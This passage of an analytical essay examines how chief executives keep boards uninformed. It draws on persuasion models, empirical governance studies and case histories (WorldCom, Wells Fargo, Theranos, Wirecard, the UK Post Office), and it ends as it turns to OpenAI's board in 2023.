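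A board that requires more certainty is harder to persuade. If approving an unsafe project is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the board should approve a project only when the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9. The chief executive can then win approval for at most 333 projects, about 33 of them unsafe.

The board can also run its own check. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more evidence would help a judge who has just heard a "guilty" result, because that result leaves the judge exactly undecided. Suppose the board's check catches one in ten of the unsafe projects that pass the chief's test. If the check comes as a surprise, the board avoids 30 mistakes. If the chief knows about it beforehand, they can loosen the test so that 333 unsafe projects pass instead of 300. The check then catches 33, but the board still approves 600 projects, 300 of them unsafe,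 so it gains nothing. A small check helps most if the chief doesn't know about it or can't change the test in response.

All this depends on commitment, meaning that the chief chooses the test before seeing the result and cannot alter the result afterwards. *Bayesian persuasion models* (2025), a set of teaching slides from Duke University, makes the same distinction between choosing a reporting rule in advance and deciding later what to disclose, and applies the model to accounting rules with a manager as the sender. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a trial before it starts. They also show that letting the chief withhold results does not change the outcome, provided that the board knows which test the chief ran and can verify whatever the chief reports.

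Chiefs who can tamper with results may even be worse off for it. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (2022) examines a leader who can sometimes replace an official report without the audience knowing. In the project example, suppose the chief can secretly turn any result into a pass with some fixed probability, and the board knows that probability. If it is 3/7 or less, the chief can compensate by making the official test stricter and still win approval 60% of the time. If it is higher, a pass wouldn't persuade the board even if the official test were perfect, so the board would approve nothing. An ordinary chief who wants projects approved therefore has a reason to keep the testers fairly independent.

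Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating gives the sender more than this one. If the board reasons correctly, starts from the right beliefs and has no other information, no chief could achieve more than 60% here, whether by silence, vagueness or cheap talk. This limit does not hold if the board trusts its chief more than it should.

### A chief who wants no advice

None of these papers models a chief executive who plans to misuse the company's technology. The senders in their models want sales, convictions, control over projects or larger investments. Applying the results to such a chief executive goes beyond what the papers claim, and some of the results no longer hold.

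The unravelling argument only partly applies to a dangerous chief. Milgrom gives two reasons why a salesman might be unable to misreport: a demonstration of the product could expose the lie, or the law might punish false advertising. Demonstrations still constrain a dangerous chief if directors can watch the model run for themselves. Punishment works only if the chief expects the penalty to arrive in time and to matter. A chief who expects to be beyond the board's reach by the time a lie comes to light has little to fear from dismissal or a lawsuit, so any statements the directors can't check are cheap talk.

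Unravelling begins when the chief executive with the most favourable information discloses it, but a chief executive with good intentions can't prove them. Directors therefore can't treat a lack of proof as a bad sign. At most, they can draw conclusions from a refusal to hand over records that do exist, such as the logs of who used the company's most capable model.

Adams and Ferreira's condition more clearly implies that a dangerous chief will never tell the board about a hidden plan if doing so invites closer monitoring. The chief may welcome advice on pricing or hiring, but wants none about the plan, so v₁ and v₀ are both zero. The left side of the condition is then zero, while the right side is positive. This holds even if the board is friendly, so being tough doesn't make a dangerous chief any less likely to reveal misuse. Toughness may still make an ordinary chief less candid, and most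 boards probably have an ordinary chief. Adams and Ferreira's idea of separating monitoring from advising suggests a compromise, in which one committee investigates possible misuse while the rest of the board remains a friendly adviser on business.

The cheap-talk result is stronger when the chief executive may be dangerous. Dangerous and sound chief executives both want the board to believe they are sound, and either can easily say so, so the board learns nothing from the assurance. Monitors who find things out directly are still useful, but Baldenius and colleagues assume that the monitors' chance of success depends on how many there are, and that a chief executive gives way to the board once monitors uncover the information. A dangerous chief executive might obstruct the monitors or ignore the board's veto.

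Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit on persuasion comes from how the board updates its beliefs, so it holds whatever the chief's motives. It offers little reassurance here, because the chief in their model needs evidence only when the board would otherwise say no. That is true of risky projects, which boards reject by default, but not of the chief's own job, because boards keep their chiefs by default. Suppose directors put the chance that their chief is dangerous at 2% and would act only at 20%. The chief keeps the job if the board learns nothing more, and so does best by reporting nothing on the subject. A board could change that default for particular powers without accusing anyone. For instance, it could refuse the chief personal access to an unreleased model until someone the chief didn't choose has tested the controls on it.

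## What do studies of many companies show?

Researchers can't directly measure how much chief executives keep from their boards, so they study what companies publish, such as how many directors are independent, which executives the CEO appointed and when directors buy shares. They then look for links to profits, pay or fraud. Most of this work covers large American companies between about 1985 and 2014.

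### Independent boards and company performance

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, found that large US companies with more independent boards did no better than the rest. They should have done better over time if independent directors supervise management better. Bhagat and Black compared the boards of 934 of the largest US companies in early 1991 with the companies' financial performance and growth from 1985 to 1995. They scored each board by subtracting its share of inside directors from its share of independent ones, so a board of ten with seven independent directors and two insiders scores 0.5. Less profitable companies tended to add independent directors, but there was no sign that this helped them.

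Independence may still make a difference, despite the missing correlation. If struggling companies add independent directors, independent boards will look worse than they are. Adams and colleagues describe a related problem, which is that companies choose boards to suit their circumstances. Suppose a company with a complicated business does best with three insiders on its board and earns 8%, while a company with a simple business does best with one insider and earns 10%. The first company would earn less than 8% if it dropped two of its insiders, but someone comparing the two companies might conclude that insiders reduce earnings.

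Studying a change in the law partly avoids this problem, because the law forces some companies to change boards they would otherwise have kept. Between 1999 and 2003, new US rules required fully independent audit committees, and then boards with a majority of independent directors. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) compared companies that did not meet the rules in 2000 with companies that already did, and followed both groups to 2005.

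Across all companies, the extra independent directors made no clear difference, much as Bhagat and Black had found. A pattern appeared once Duchin and colleagues sorted companies by how hard it is for an outsider to learn about them. They judged this by how many stock analysts forecast a company's earnings, how much the analysts disagreed and how wrong they turned out to be. Tung (2011), in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*, gives the estimated effect of a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors:

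| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies easiest to learn about | Quarter hardest to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (profit relative to what the company owns) | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the cost of replacing the assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

The average was roughly zero because gains at some companies offset losses at others. This is some of the best evidence that directors need information as well as independence. Directors' financial expertise and executive posts elsewhere made no significant difference, so better qualifications may not make up for an outside director's lack of information about the company.

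The weakest point is using analysts to stand in for directors. Tung notes that directors have much better access to a company than analysts do, and that managers influence the measure when they decide how much guidance to give analysts. The measure can also miss what matters at an AI company. Many analysts follow Alphabet, the owner of Google, but someone who can forecast its advertising revenue may know nothing about the safety tests of its AI models.

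CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) points out that some companies complied with the new rules without replacing anyone, because directors they already had could count as independent under the new definition. If performance changed at those companies too, new directors could not be the reason.

Results from Japan are more favourable to outsiders. A 2014 revision of Japanese company law required listed companies to have at least one outside director, when about half had none. Tsukioka (2018), in *Does the mandatory adoption of outside directors improve firm performance?*, found that profitability rose at companies that had to appoint an outsider, relative to those that had done so voluntarily. Japan also introduced a corporate governance code in 2015, which may explain part of the rise. Still, adding an outsider may well help more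 when a board has only executives than when it already consists mostly of outsiders.

Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009) examined boards on which most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. These boards gave their chiefs less excess pay and were more likely to make a chief's job depend on results, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions and had lower market values, especially if the business was complex. This fits Adams and Ferreira's prediction that closer monitoring can make a board less useful as an adviser. It could also mean that directors with heavy committee work had less time for strategy, whatever the chief told them.

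### Boards whose only insider is the chief

Mitchell's argument about structural holes applies most directly to boards on which the chief is the only executive. *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board* (Faleye, 2015) covers about 2,900 US companies from 1998 to 2011, with 20,086 yearly observations. The share of companies whose chief was the only executive on the board rose from 36% to 70% over that period.

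These companies had a return on assets 0.78 percentage points lower than otherwise similar companies, a gap equal to about 8% of the average return of 9.7%. Their Tobin's Q was 4.2% lower. If missing information explains the gap in returns, the gap should be widest at companies that need less outside advice and whose projects are hard for outsiders to check. Faleye found a gap of 0.88 percentage points at those companies and 0.47 at the others.

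Executives who never sit on the board also miss the chance to learn how it works, which may explain part of the loss regardless of what the board knows. Faleye found that newly promoted chiefs who had not sat on the board did worse than those who had, but only for the first two years.

Poor performance might also lead companies to remove insiders, rather than result from their removal. Faleye answers that the share of companies with lone-insider boards rose every year, while average profitability fell and recovered twice, so a general slump can't explain the rise. Weaker companies might still have been the ones removing insiders in any given year, but Faleye reports that the result held in further tests of this possibility.

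*Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017), a study of S&P 1500 companies from 2003 to 2014, found that chief executives who were the only insiders on their boards received excess pay and that their companies performed worse. Posner (2017), who summarises the study for a law firm, reports that these chiefs were paid about 81% more than their peers, and that their companies had profits about 10% lower and a 27% higher likelihood of financial misconduct. Companies with two or three insiders did not have the same problems with pay and performance.

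The 27% is a relative increase, so if 30 in every 1,000 companies with other insiders had a case of misconduct, about 38 in every 1,000 lone-insider companies would. Zorn and colleagues measured misconduct by counting material restatements in which a company told investors to stop relying on its earlier accounts. This measure includes some honest mistakes and misses fraud that nobody discovers. A vigilant board might even cause more restatements by finding more errors.

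Attention from stock analysts and large investors reduced the problems with pay and performance at lone-insider companies, but Posner notes that it did not reduce misconduct. Outsiders who study a company's published results may not see misconduct that an executive on the board would notice.

Powerful chiefs may also choose a lone-insider board for themselves. In *The Structural Elaboration of Board Independence*, which Faleye cites, Joseph, Ocasio and McDonnell followed 250 of the largest US companies from 1981 to 2007. They found that companies were more likely to adopt such a board when it served the chief's interests and the chief had the power to get it. The chief could then appear to favour independence while becoming the main link between the company and its directors. The finding supports Mitchell's account of how chiefs gain power, but it weakens the comparisons by Faleye and by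 Zorn and colleagues, because a chief powerful enough to remove the other insiders might have caused the high pay and poor results even without such a board.

### What directors' share trades reveal

Critics of independent boards worry that executives can withhold information from directors. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2009) tests this by looking at how directors trade their own company's shares. If directors know something other investors don't, the shares they buy should then rise more than comparable shares. The difference is called an abnormal return. If the directors' shares rise 9% while comparable shares rise 4%, the abnormal return is five percentage points.

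Ravina and Sapienza found that independent directors earned substantial abnormal returns when they bought their company's stock, and that over most periods executives of the same company did only a little better. Independent directors also beat the market when they sold before bad news or around a restatement announcement. Those on the audit committee earned more than other independent directors at the same company, perhaps because they deal with the auditors and the accounts.

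These results are evidence against the idea that independent directors know almost nothing. However, Ravina and Sapienza found that executives' advantage over independent directors was larger at companies with weak governance, where shareholders most needed those directors to be well informed.

Directors' trades can show only whether they knew something that matters to the share price, and only for directors who trade. A director might know that sales are about to jump but not that an engineer wanted to delay the product. The trades are also weak evidence of whether directors used their knowledge to supervise anyone. A director who sells shares before a restatement may have suspected a problem and done nothing to fix it.

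### How chiefs respond to more independent boards

A chief executive who loses formal control over the board can still try to influence directors personally. *Board games* (Westphal, 1998) combines a survey of chief executives and outside directors at 221 large and medium-sized US companies with records of strategy and pay. Where boards had become more independent of management, chief executives did more to persuade directors and ingratiate themselves with them, for instance through flattery and favours. These efforts offset the effects of the board's greater independence on the company's strategy and the chief executive's pay.

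Westphal's work is valuable because it measures behaviour that can't be seen in lists of board members. But it relies on people's descriptions of their own relationships, and a chief executive may not admit to flattering a director, or may sincerely see the flattery as friendliness. Persuasion can also help a board if the chief executive's arguments are good.

Chief executives can also build support among senior staff. Kim and Lu studied the US stock exchanges' requirement that boards have an independent majority, comparing changes at companies the rule affected with changes at companies that already complied. Chiefs at the affected companies ended up with more top executives they had hired or promoted, and more who had worked with them before. Higher executive turnover did not explain the difference. The companies where chiefs gained power in this way also made less profitable acquisition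 bids and had lower market values.

This makes the information problem worse than it would appear from counting directors. A company may remove executives from its board to make it more independent, but the chief executive may then fill the management team with people who owe the chief their jobs. A director who wanted another view of the company would then have fewer people to ask.

### Executives and directors whom the chief appointed

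Top executives who joined a company before its chief took office may be freer to disagree with the chief. In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2013), Augustin Landier, Julien Sauvagnat, David Sraer and David Thesmar measured this freedom by the share of such executives in top management. Companies with a smaller share were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. The result held after accounting for board independence.

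One interpretation is that a chief has to convince colleagues before carrying out a bad idea, even when they formally report to the chief. But a new chief may replace the old team because the company is already in trouble, and good executives may leave a company they expect to decline. Either would produce the same pattern even if no executive had restrained the chief.

In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud* (2015), Vikramaditya Khanna, Han Kim and Yao Lu found that companies were more likely to commit fraud when the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Fraud at these companies was also less likely to be discovered, and the chief executive was less likely to lose the job when it was. Khanna and colleagues suggest that appointees make fraud easier to coordinate and to hide.

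The researchers had to account for undetected fraud, because they see only the frauds that someone has caught. Suppose 1,000 companies with independent-minded executives have 50 frauds, and investigators catch half of them. Another 1,000 companies, where the chief executive appointed most of the other executives, have 80 frauds, and investigators catch a quarter. Researchers would count 25 frauds in the first group and 20 in the second, so the group with more fraud would look more honest.

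Khanna and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimates the chance that a company commits fraud and the chance that the fraud is detected. The model needs factors that affect one of these chances but not the other. For example, unusual growth in lawsuits across an industry might make detection more likely without changing how many companies had already cheated. If the chosen factors affect both chances, the estimates can be wrong, and there is no full list of frauds to check them against.

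The evidence on shared backgrounds is less consistent. Khanna and colleagues found that ties from past jobs, education or social organisations had no significant effect on fraud. However, Tung describes a study by Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim that found such ties did affect pay. Hwang and Kim studied Fortune 100 companies from 1996 to 2005 and looked for five kinds of link between directors and chiefs: university, military service, home region, academic subject and industry. They treated a director with two or more links as socially dependent on the chief.

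Boards with a majority of directors independent in the usual sense paid their chiefs about as much as other boards did. When a majority were also socially independent, pay was $3.3 million lower on average. Average pay across the whole sample was $12.8 million. Tung's main reservation is that Hwang and Kim did not account for whether directors had joined after the chief. This matters because a chief's friends may be more likely to have joined after the chief, and research on co-opted directors links such directors to weaker monitoring.

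There is also evidence that chiefs do not simply fill boards with friends. Klein (1998), in *Affiliated Directors*, examined more than 400 S&P 500 companies in each of 1992 and 1993. She tested whether directors with business or family ties to the company, such as its lawyers and bankers, were more common where the chief had influence over nominations. Apart from the chief's relatives, they were generally no more common at those companies. Companies seemed to choose the other directors with ties because they needed their expertise or connections. The data are old, and the number of directors with business ties is weak evidence about directors whom the chief knows in other ways.

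A well-connected independent director may be better able to resist a chief executive. *Powerful Independent Directors* tests this on data from 1998 to 2009 by looking at sudden deaths, since companies do not choose when a director dies. Share prices fell when the director who died had strong connections to other business leaders. Investors evidently valued these directors, but the price falls do not show whether this was because they restrained the chief executive or because they brought in business.

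### What happens in the meeting

Board minutes reveal more about how a board works than a list of its directors does. *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), by Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach, uses minutes from eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. About 67% of the matters directors discussed concerned supervision. Management gave directors only one option in 99% of cases, and directors disagreed with the chief executive in 2.5%.

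The directors did more than vote, although their voting record looks like that of the passive board Mace described. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of matters and took some initiative on about 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's position.

The low rate of disagreement is hard to interpret. A chief executive who expects objections may change a proposal before the meeting or leave it off the agenda, and the minutes will then show no disagreement. Minutes also leave things out, because the people who write them know that regulators or a court may read them later. The eleven companies also had a government shareholder, so they may not resemble a private technology company with a powerful founder.

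Recent surveys, such as Corporate Board Member's, also record directors' complaints about the information they get. Such surveys are better at detecting poor presentation than concealment, because directors can rate only the material that reaches them. They know when a board pack is too long or arrives late, but they may give high marks to a short, clear paper that omits a serious problem.

### Why the samples cannot settle the question about dangerous chiefs

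None of these samples includes a known case of a chief executive using a company's technology to cause a catastrophe or seize power, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how much any kind of board changes that risk. Larger samples would not help much. If one company in 10,000 had such a chief executive in any given year, Faleye's 20,086 observations would contain about two cases, far too few to compare different boards. Even those two might not show up in the data if the chief executives had not yet acted.

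Fraud is an imperfect substitute for misuse because it leaves traces in the accounts, while a dangerous chief executive's accounts may be entirely correct. The fraud studies suggest that loyal appointees make wrongdoing easier to hide. The same could be true of misuse, but the studies give no reason to expect an effect of the same size.

Some of the measures also don't work at companies whose founders still run them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, co-founded the company, so no executive there joined before he took the job. Anthropic would therefore get the worst possible score on Landier and colleagues' measure, however often its executives challenge him.

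## How have executives kept boards uninformed in known corporate failures?

Unlike comparisons of many companies, an investigation into one company can sometimes show who withheld a particular fact, because investigators read the drafts and emails behind a board paper. In each of the five cases here, employees or advisers knew of serious trouble well before the board acted on it, though it was not always the chief executive who kept it from the directors.

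### WorldCom

WorldCom, an American telephone company, made more than $9 billion of false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. Its largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data. In 2001 the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff start recording billions of dollars of these costs as assets, as though the company had bought equipment. This raised reported profit, because a company deducts an ordinary expense at once but spreads the cost of an asset over several years.

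The board later asked three new directors, Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, to investigate. Their *Report of Investigation* (2003) found no evidence that any director other than Sullivan and the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had known of the false accounting. The others had received about as much financial detail as most well-run boards of the time. But the fraud was meant to make their papers look normal. The false entries kept reported line costs at about 42% of revenue, in line with earlier periods, although the true figure was typically above 50%.

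Directors had asked for cuts in capital spending, and their reports showed it falling. Actual spending had fallen much further than the reports showed, because the false assets inflated the reported figure. A board that knew the company's operations better might have noticed the discrepancy.

Many of the accounting staff knew or suspected that the entries were wrong but feared losing their jobs if they objected forcefully. The internal audit department reported mostly to Sullivan, and one senior manager had never heard of the department. WorldCom staff repeatedly refused requests from the company's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, to see the computerised ledger. Andersen did not report these refusals to the board's audit committee, which met for as little as three to five hours a year.

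Ebbers resigned in April 2002. Within two months, internal auditors led by Cynthia Cooper were reviewing capital spending and questioning the entries, although Sullivan discouraged them. Sullivan then asked Max Bobbitt, the chair of the audit committee, to wait until the end of the week before telling the committee. Sullivan wanted time to look for other costs to reclassify, but Bobbitt refused.

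The committee met on 20 June. Sullivan's explanation seemed reasonable to some of the non-accountants there, and some thought that KPMG, the company's new auditors, didn't understand the industry. Sullivan had until the following Monday to support his case in writing. That day KPMG rejected his theory, Andersen withdrew its approval of the 2001 accounts, and Sullivan lost his job soon afterwards. It mattered that Bobbitt refused to wait and that there were accountants in the room who could contradict a confident finance chief.

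Sullivan, the other executive on WorldCom's board besides chief executive Ebbers, was running the fraud. This fits poorly with Mitchell's expectation that a board learns more when executives other than the chief sit on it. Sullivan told Bobbitt that Ebbers had known the sum involved to within $100 million. Beresford and colleagues could not interview Sullivan or Ebbers and had no direct evidence that Ebbers knew the sum, but a jury convicted him of fraud in 2005.

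### Wells Fargo

Branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened accounts that customers had not authorised, often because managers pressed them to meet sales goals. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which its independent directors commissioned and approved, traces how the number of dismissals disappeared from a board paper.

Before 2014, directors on the audit committee received quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages that grouped sales misconduct with embezzlement, expense fraud and other staff offences. After a *Los Angeles Times* article drew more attention to the subject in December 2013, the risk committee's papers listed sales practices as a high risk, along with 18 other noteworthy risks. In February 2015 management lowered the rating to medium, and the audit department told directors that its reviews had found no reportable problems. These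 departments were separate from the branches, but the report describes a culture in which they deferred to the heads of each business.

In May 2015 the city of Los Angeles sued Wells Fargo, and the chair of the board's risk committee, Enrique Hernandez, asked for a full presentation. The chief executive, John Stumpf, read a draft and told its writers that directors would want more information, including the number of employees dismissed. In the next draft, the writers disclosed that the bank had dismissed about 1% of employees in its regional branch business for sales violations in 2013 and 2014.

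A lawyer questioned the figure, and it was removed from the paper during a conference call. None of the participants interviewed by investigators remembered why. Emails suggest that the division's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, called the figure unreliable and that the division's head, Carrie Tolstedt, supported her. The head of internal investigations had defended the data and supplied exact counts of 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

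The committee instead heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs after one investigation, which had looked for people who changed at least 50 customer phone numbers in three months, mainly to frustrate quality-control calls. The figure of 230 was correct for that investigation, but it was about a tenth of the two-year total of 2,522. Directors left the meeting thinking the bank had dismissed 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California.

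Wells Fargo's directors were unhappy with Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's retail division. Enrique Hernandez, the chair of the board's risk committee, came to believe that she was deliberately misleading the board. In December 2015, he and the lead independent director told John Stumpf, the chief executive, that she could no longer run the division effectively. But two months later, a board committee accepted Stumpf's advice to treat her like the other senior executives when setting pay. Directors first saw accurate annual totals of dismissals for sales misconduct in May 2016. In September, they learned from a regulator's settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over roughly five years.

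Stumpf, the chief executive, had asked for the figure and did not remove it. According to the report, his failing was to trust Tolstedt's division to fix itself. The case supports Mitchell's point that managers below the chief executive can filter information too. This account has some support from outside the board. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination over a May 2015 memorandum that omitted the dismissal figures.

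### Theranos

Theranos claimed that it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, filled the board with famous people, including the former US secretary of state George Shultz. Shultz's grandson Tyler worked in the company's laboratory. The journalist John Carreyrou tells the story in *Bad Blood* (2018).

Tyler Shultz found that the company's machines gave inconsistent results and that staff discarded unfavorable data when assessing them. In 2014 he wrote to Holmes, received a scornful reply from her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, and resigned. He also told his grandfather, George Shultz, who was a director, without going through a manager. Tyler had seen the tests himself, but George believed Holmes and told Tyler he was wrong.

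George Shultz was in his nineties and had no training in laboratory work, so the company could present his grandson as a junior employee who had misunderstood the science. Asking an independent specialist to compare the machines' results with those of ordinary laboratory equipment would have been a better way to settle the question than asking Holmes.

The board had also been warned earlier. According to Carreyrou, two executives told directors in 2008 that the company's revenue forecasts were inflated. The directors decided to replace Holmes as chief executive, but changed their minds after she argued with them for about two hours. Holmes then got rid of both executives. By the end of 2013 she held more than 99% of the shareholder votes, so the directors who heard Tyler's warning could hardly have removed her.

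Tyler Shultz complained to a state regulator and became one of Carreyrou's sources. Another former employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to federal regulators. *The Wall Street Journal* published Carreyrou's first article in October 2015, and federal inspectors found serious faults in the laboratory soon afterwards. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

### Wirecard

German public companies usually have two boards. A management board runs the company, and a supervisory board, which executives cannot join, appoints and oversees the management board. At Wirecard, a payments company, the supervisory board relied on the chief executive, Markus Braun, and his colleagues for information about the Asian business that produced much of the reported profit. Partner companies handled many of the payments in that business, and the proceeds were supposedly held in trust accounts in Asia.

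The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015 and later published material from insiders. Wirecard answered that speculators were manipulating its share price. In 2019 the German financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting on a fall in the shares. ClickOrlando's *German finance minister, auditors faulted in Wirecard probe* (2021) notes that the ban made the company's story more believable. A supervisory board that doubted the newspaper could cite the regulator's ban and years of approved accounts.

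Those approvals were less reliable than they seemed. BNN Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator* reports that the auditor, EY, raised about 20 issues with the 2016 accounts. It then approved the accounts based on late answers from the company, without getting documents to prove those answers. The investigator also concluded that EY had failed to scrutinise the Asian operations when it audited the 2018 results, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, which may be true, but a company's own explanations are weak evidence that it is not committing fraud.

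In October 2019, after the newspaper published internal documents, Wirecard's supervisory board commissioned a special audit from KPMG. On 22 April 2020, Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found nothing that required corrections to the company's accounts. In its report, released six days later, KPMG said it could not verify whether much of the Asian revenue existed. This discrepancy is a good reason for directors to receive an investigator's report directly from the investigator.

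BTW Media reports that Wirecard announced on 18 June that EY could not find sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts, and said four days later that the money probably did not exist. Prosecutors charged Braun with fraud in 2022. Braun denied the charge and said that others had deceived him, so the case does not establish how much of the concealment he did himself. The scandal led to a German law that gave audit committees more direct access to senior staff.

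### The Post Office

The UK Post Office, which the government owns, kept its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmasters who ran the branches. It prosecuted hundreds of them, using Horizon's records as evidence. Errors in the system could produce false shortfalls, and many of those convicted were innocent.

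A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams asked two governance experts, Dawson and Steward, to review some of its evidence. *Reflections on a Selection of Evidence Before the Inquiry* (Dawson and Steward, 2024) gives their opinions rather than findings of fact. It traces warnings back to 2004, when an expert in a civil case concluded that Horizon was defective. Dawson and Steward saw no evidence that the executives who learned of this told the board.

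In July 2013, Second Sight, a firm of investigators that the Post Office had hired, reported that it had so far found no system-wide problem with Horizon. But it had found two defects that affected 76 branches, and it criticised how the Post Office investigated subpostmasters. The chief executive, Paula Vennells, stressed to the board that Second Sight had so far found no system-wide problem. Earlier that month, she had told directors about "anomalies", a word she chose after asking colleagues for something milder than "bugs".

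Meanwhile, a barrister, Simon Clarke, had told the general counsel, Susan Crichton, that a prosecution witness's evidence was tainted. The witness, an engineer from Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, had testified without disclosing bugs he knew about. Clarke said the Post Office had to find out which defendants should have received this information. He gave this advice orally on 3 July and in writing two weeks later.

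The board met between those dates, on 16 July. Crichton waited outside to present her paper on Second Sight's report, but the chair, Alice Perkins, never called her in. Perkins said the other directors wanted to criticise Crichton's handling of the review. When the company secretary suggested fetching Crichton because she knew the details, Perkins said no. Vennells presented the paper instead. The board did not see Clarke's advice, and Perkins told the inquiry she first heard of it in November 2020.

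Crichton might not have raised it even if she had been in the room, since she told the inquiry that she had not considered it a priority for the board. But by leaving her outside, the board's own chair cut the directors off from the only senior lawyer who could have explained why past convictions were in doubt.

The directors still had information about possible wrongful convictions. Crichton's four-page paper listed the possibility of unsafe convictions among the main concerns of MPs and campaigners. An annex said that outside lawyers had advised a review of criminal cases going back to January 2010. Another paper for the same meeting listed ten criminal cases. According to the minutes, directors asked about claims for wrongful prosecution and whether Crichton was implicated, and then asked the finance chief about insurance. The minutes do not mention anyone asking whether innocent people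 had gone to prison.

Dawson and Steward think the board misjudged what kind of problem it had. Executives described Horizon as an operational matter. That November, "allegations" about the system were at the top of the company's list of risks, but the list did not include the risk that the Post Office had convicted innocent people. Some directors had not known that the company brought its own prosecutions.

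The subpostmasters eventually exposed the truth through the courts. A High Court judge ruled in 2019 that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, and the Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in large numbers in 2021. The first volume of Williams's own report, published in July 2025, dealt mainly with the harm to victims and their compensation. According to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*, he also found that senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the system could make errors. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the other five volumes were still some months from completion. His conclusions about the board could therefore differ from those of the two experts.

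### Did the boards lack information?

| Company | Who knew | What stopped the information | What directors heard instead | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | Finance chief and accounting staff | Fear of dismissal; tight control of the ledger | Costs were steady and revenue was growing | Internal auditors, after the chief had left |
| Wells Fargo | Internal investigators and the division's leaders | Division leaders objected to a figure in the board paper | The bank had dismissed 230 people | The press, a city lawsuit and regulators |
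| Theranos | Laboratory staff | A director believed the founder over his grandson | The technology worked | Former employees, the press and inspectors |
| Wirecard | People inside the company who knew the Asian sales were false | Auditors accepted answers without proof | Speculators were attacking the shares | The press, a special audit and missing bank evidence |
| Post Office | In-house lawyers and the supplier's engineers | Lawyers did not pass on the advice; the chair kept the general counsel out | Horizon had no systemic fault | Subpostmasters' court cases |

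WorldCom's directors came closest to simply lacking the information. But they knew that the company had lent Ebbers money and guaranteed his debts, eventually for more than $400 million, so that he would not have to sell his WorldCom shares. The arrangement gave him a strong personal reason to keep the share price up. One director explained the board's silence by saying Ebbers was a grown-up who could manage his own affairs. The directors also asked little about other large decisions. Light Reading's *Reports* describes how Ebbers pushed through the $6 billion purchase of Intermedia after about an hour and a half of checks.

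A Theranos director received an accurate warning from a witness he knew well and gave it too little weight. The other three boards knew some of the facts but lacked the one that would have made the problem hard to dismiss. Wells Fargo's directors had doubts about Tolstedt but no count of the dismissals. Wirecard's board had seen the press reports without getting proof that the bank balances existed. The Post Office board knew that lawyers wanted old cases reviewed, but not that a prosecution witness had withheld what he knew.

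More information would probably have helped most at Wells Fargo, where someone removed the very figure directors had asked for. It might have done little at the Post Office, where directors did not follow up the warnings already in their papers. George Shultz instead needed a way to test two conflicting accounts without relying on the person he was asking about.

### How far the record can be trusted

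Mitchell points out that boards facing lawsuits have an interest in blaming managers and pleading ignorance, although he thinks uninformed boards have been common enough for the claim to be plausible. This interest makes the Wells Fargo report harder to assess, because four of the bank's independent directors oversaw the investigation and were also to advise the board on whether to accept shareholders' demands for legal action.

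The directors also had their seats to defend. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* notes that, the week before the report came out, a firm that advises investors recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complained that the report largely ignored the board's part in the scandal. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* traces red flags back to an internal investigation in 2004, but this doesn't prove that any director saw them. The account of the deleted figure is more reliable than what the directors said they believed, because it rests on emails and drafts, and Tolstedt's guilty plea supports it.

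The WorldCom investigators had less reason to protect themselves, since they joined the board after the fraud. But some of the central figures would not or could not speak to them, and many of the accounting records were missing or disorganized.

The other caution is that all five cases came to light. They left traces that someone outside the boardroom could eventually follow, such as empty bank accounts, faulty blood tests or wrongful convictions. The cases leave out successful concealment, as the fraud studies do, and boards that discovered a problem early and dealt with it quietly. They therefore cannot show how often executives deceive boards or how often boards catch them.

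## What did OpenAI's board know in 2023, and how did it find out?

In most of those five cases, directors acted only after a regulator, a newspaper or a court had begun to uncover the problem. OpenAI's directors acted sooner, dismissing Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, when the business was growing fast and there was no public scandal. They had learned most of what they held against him from inside the company or by luck.

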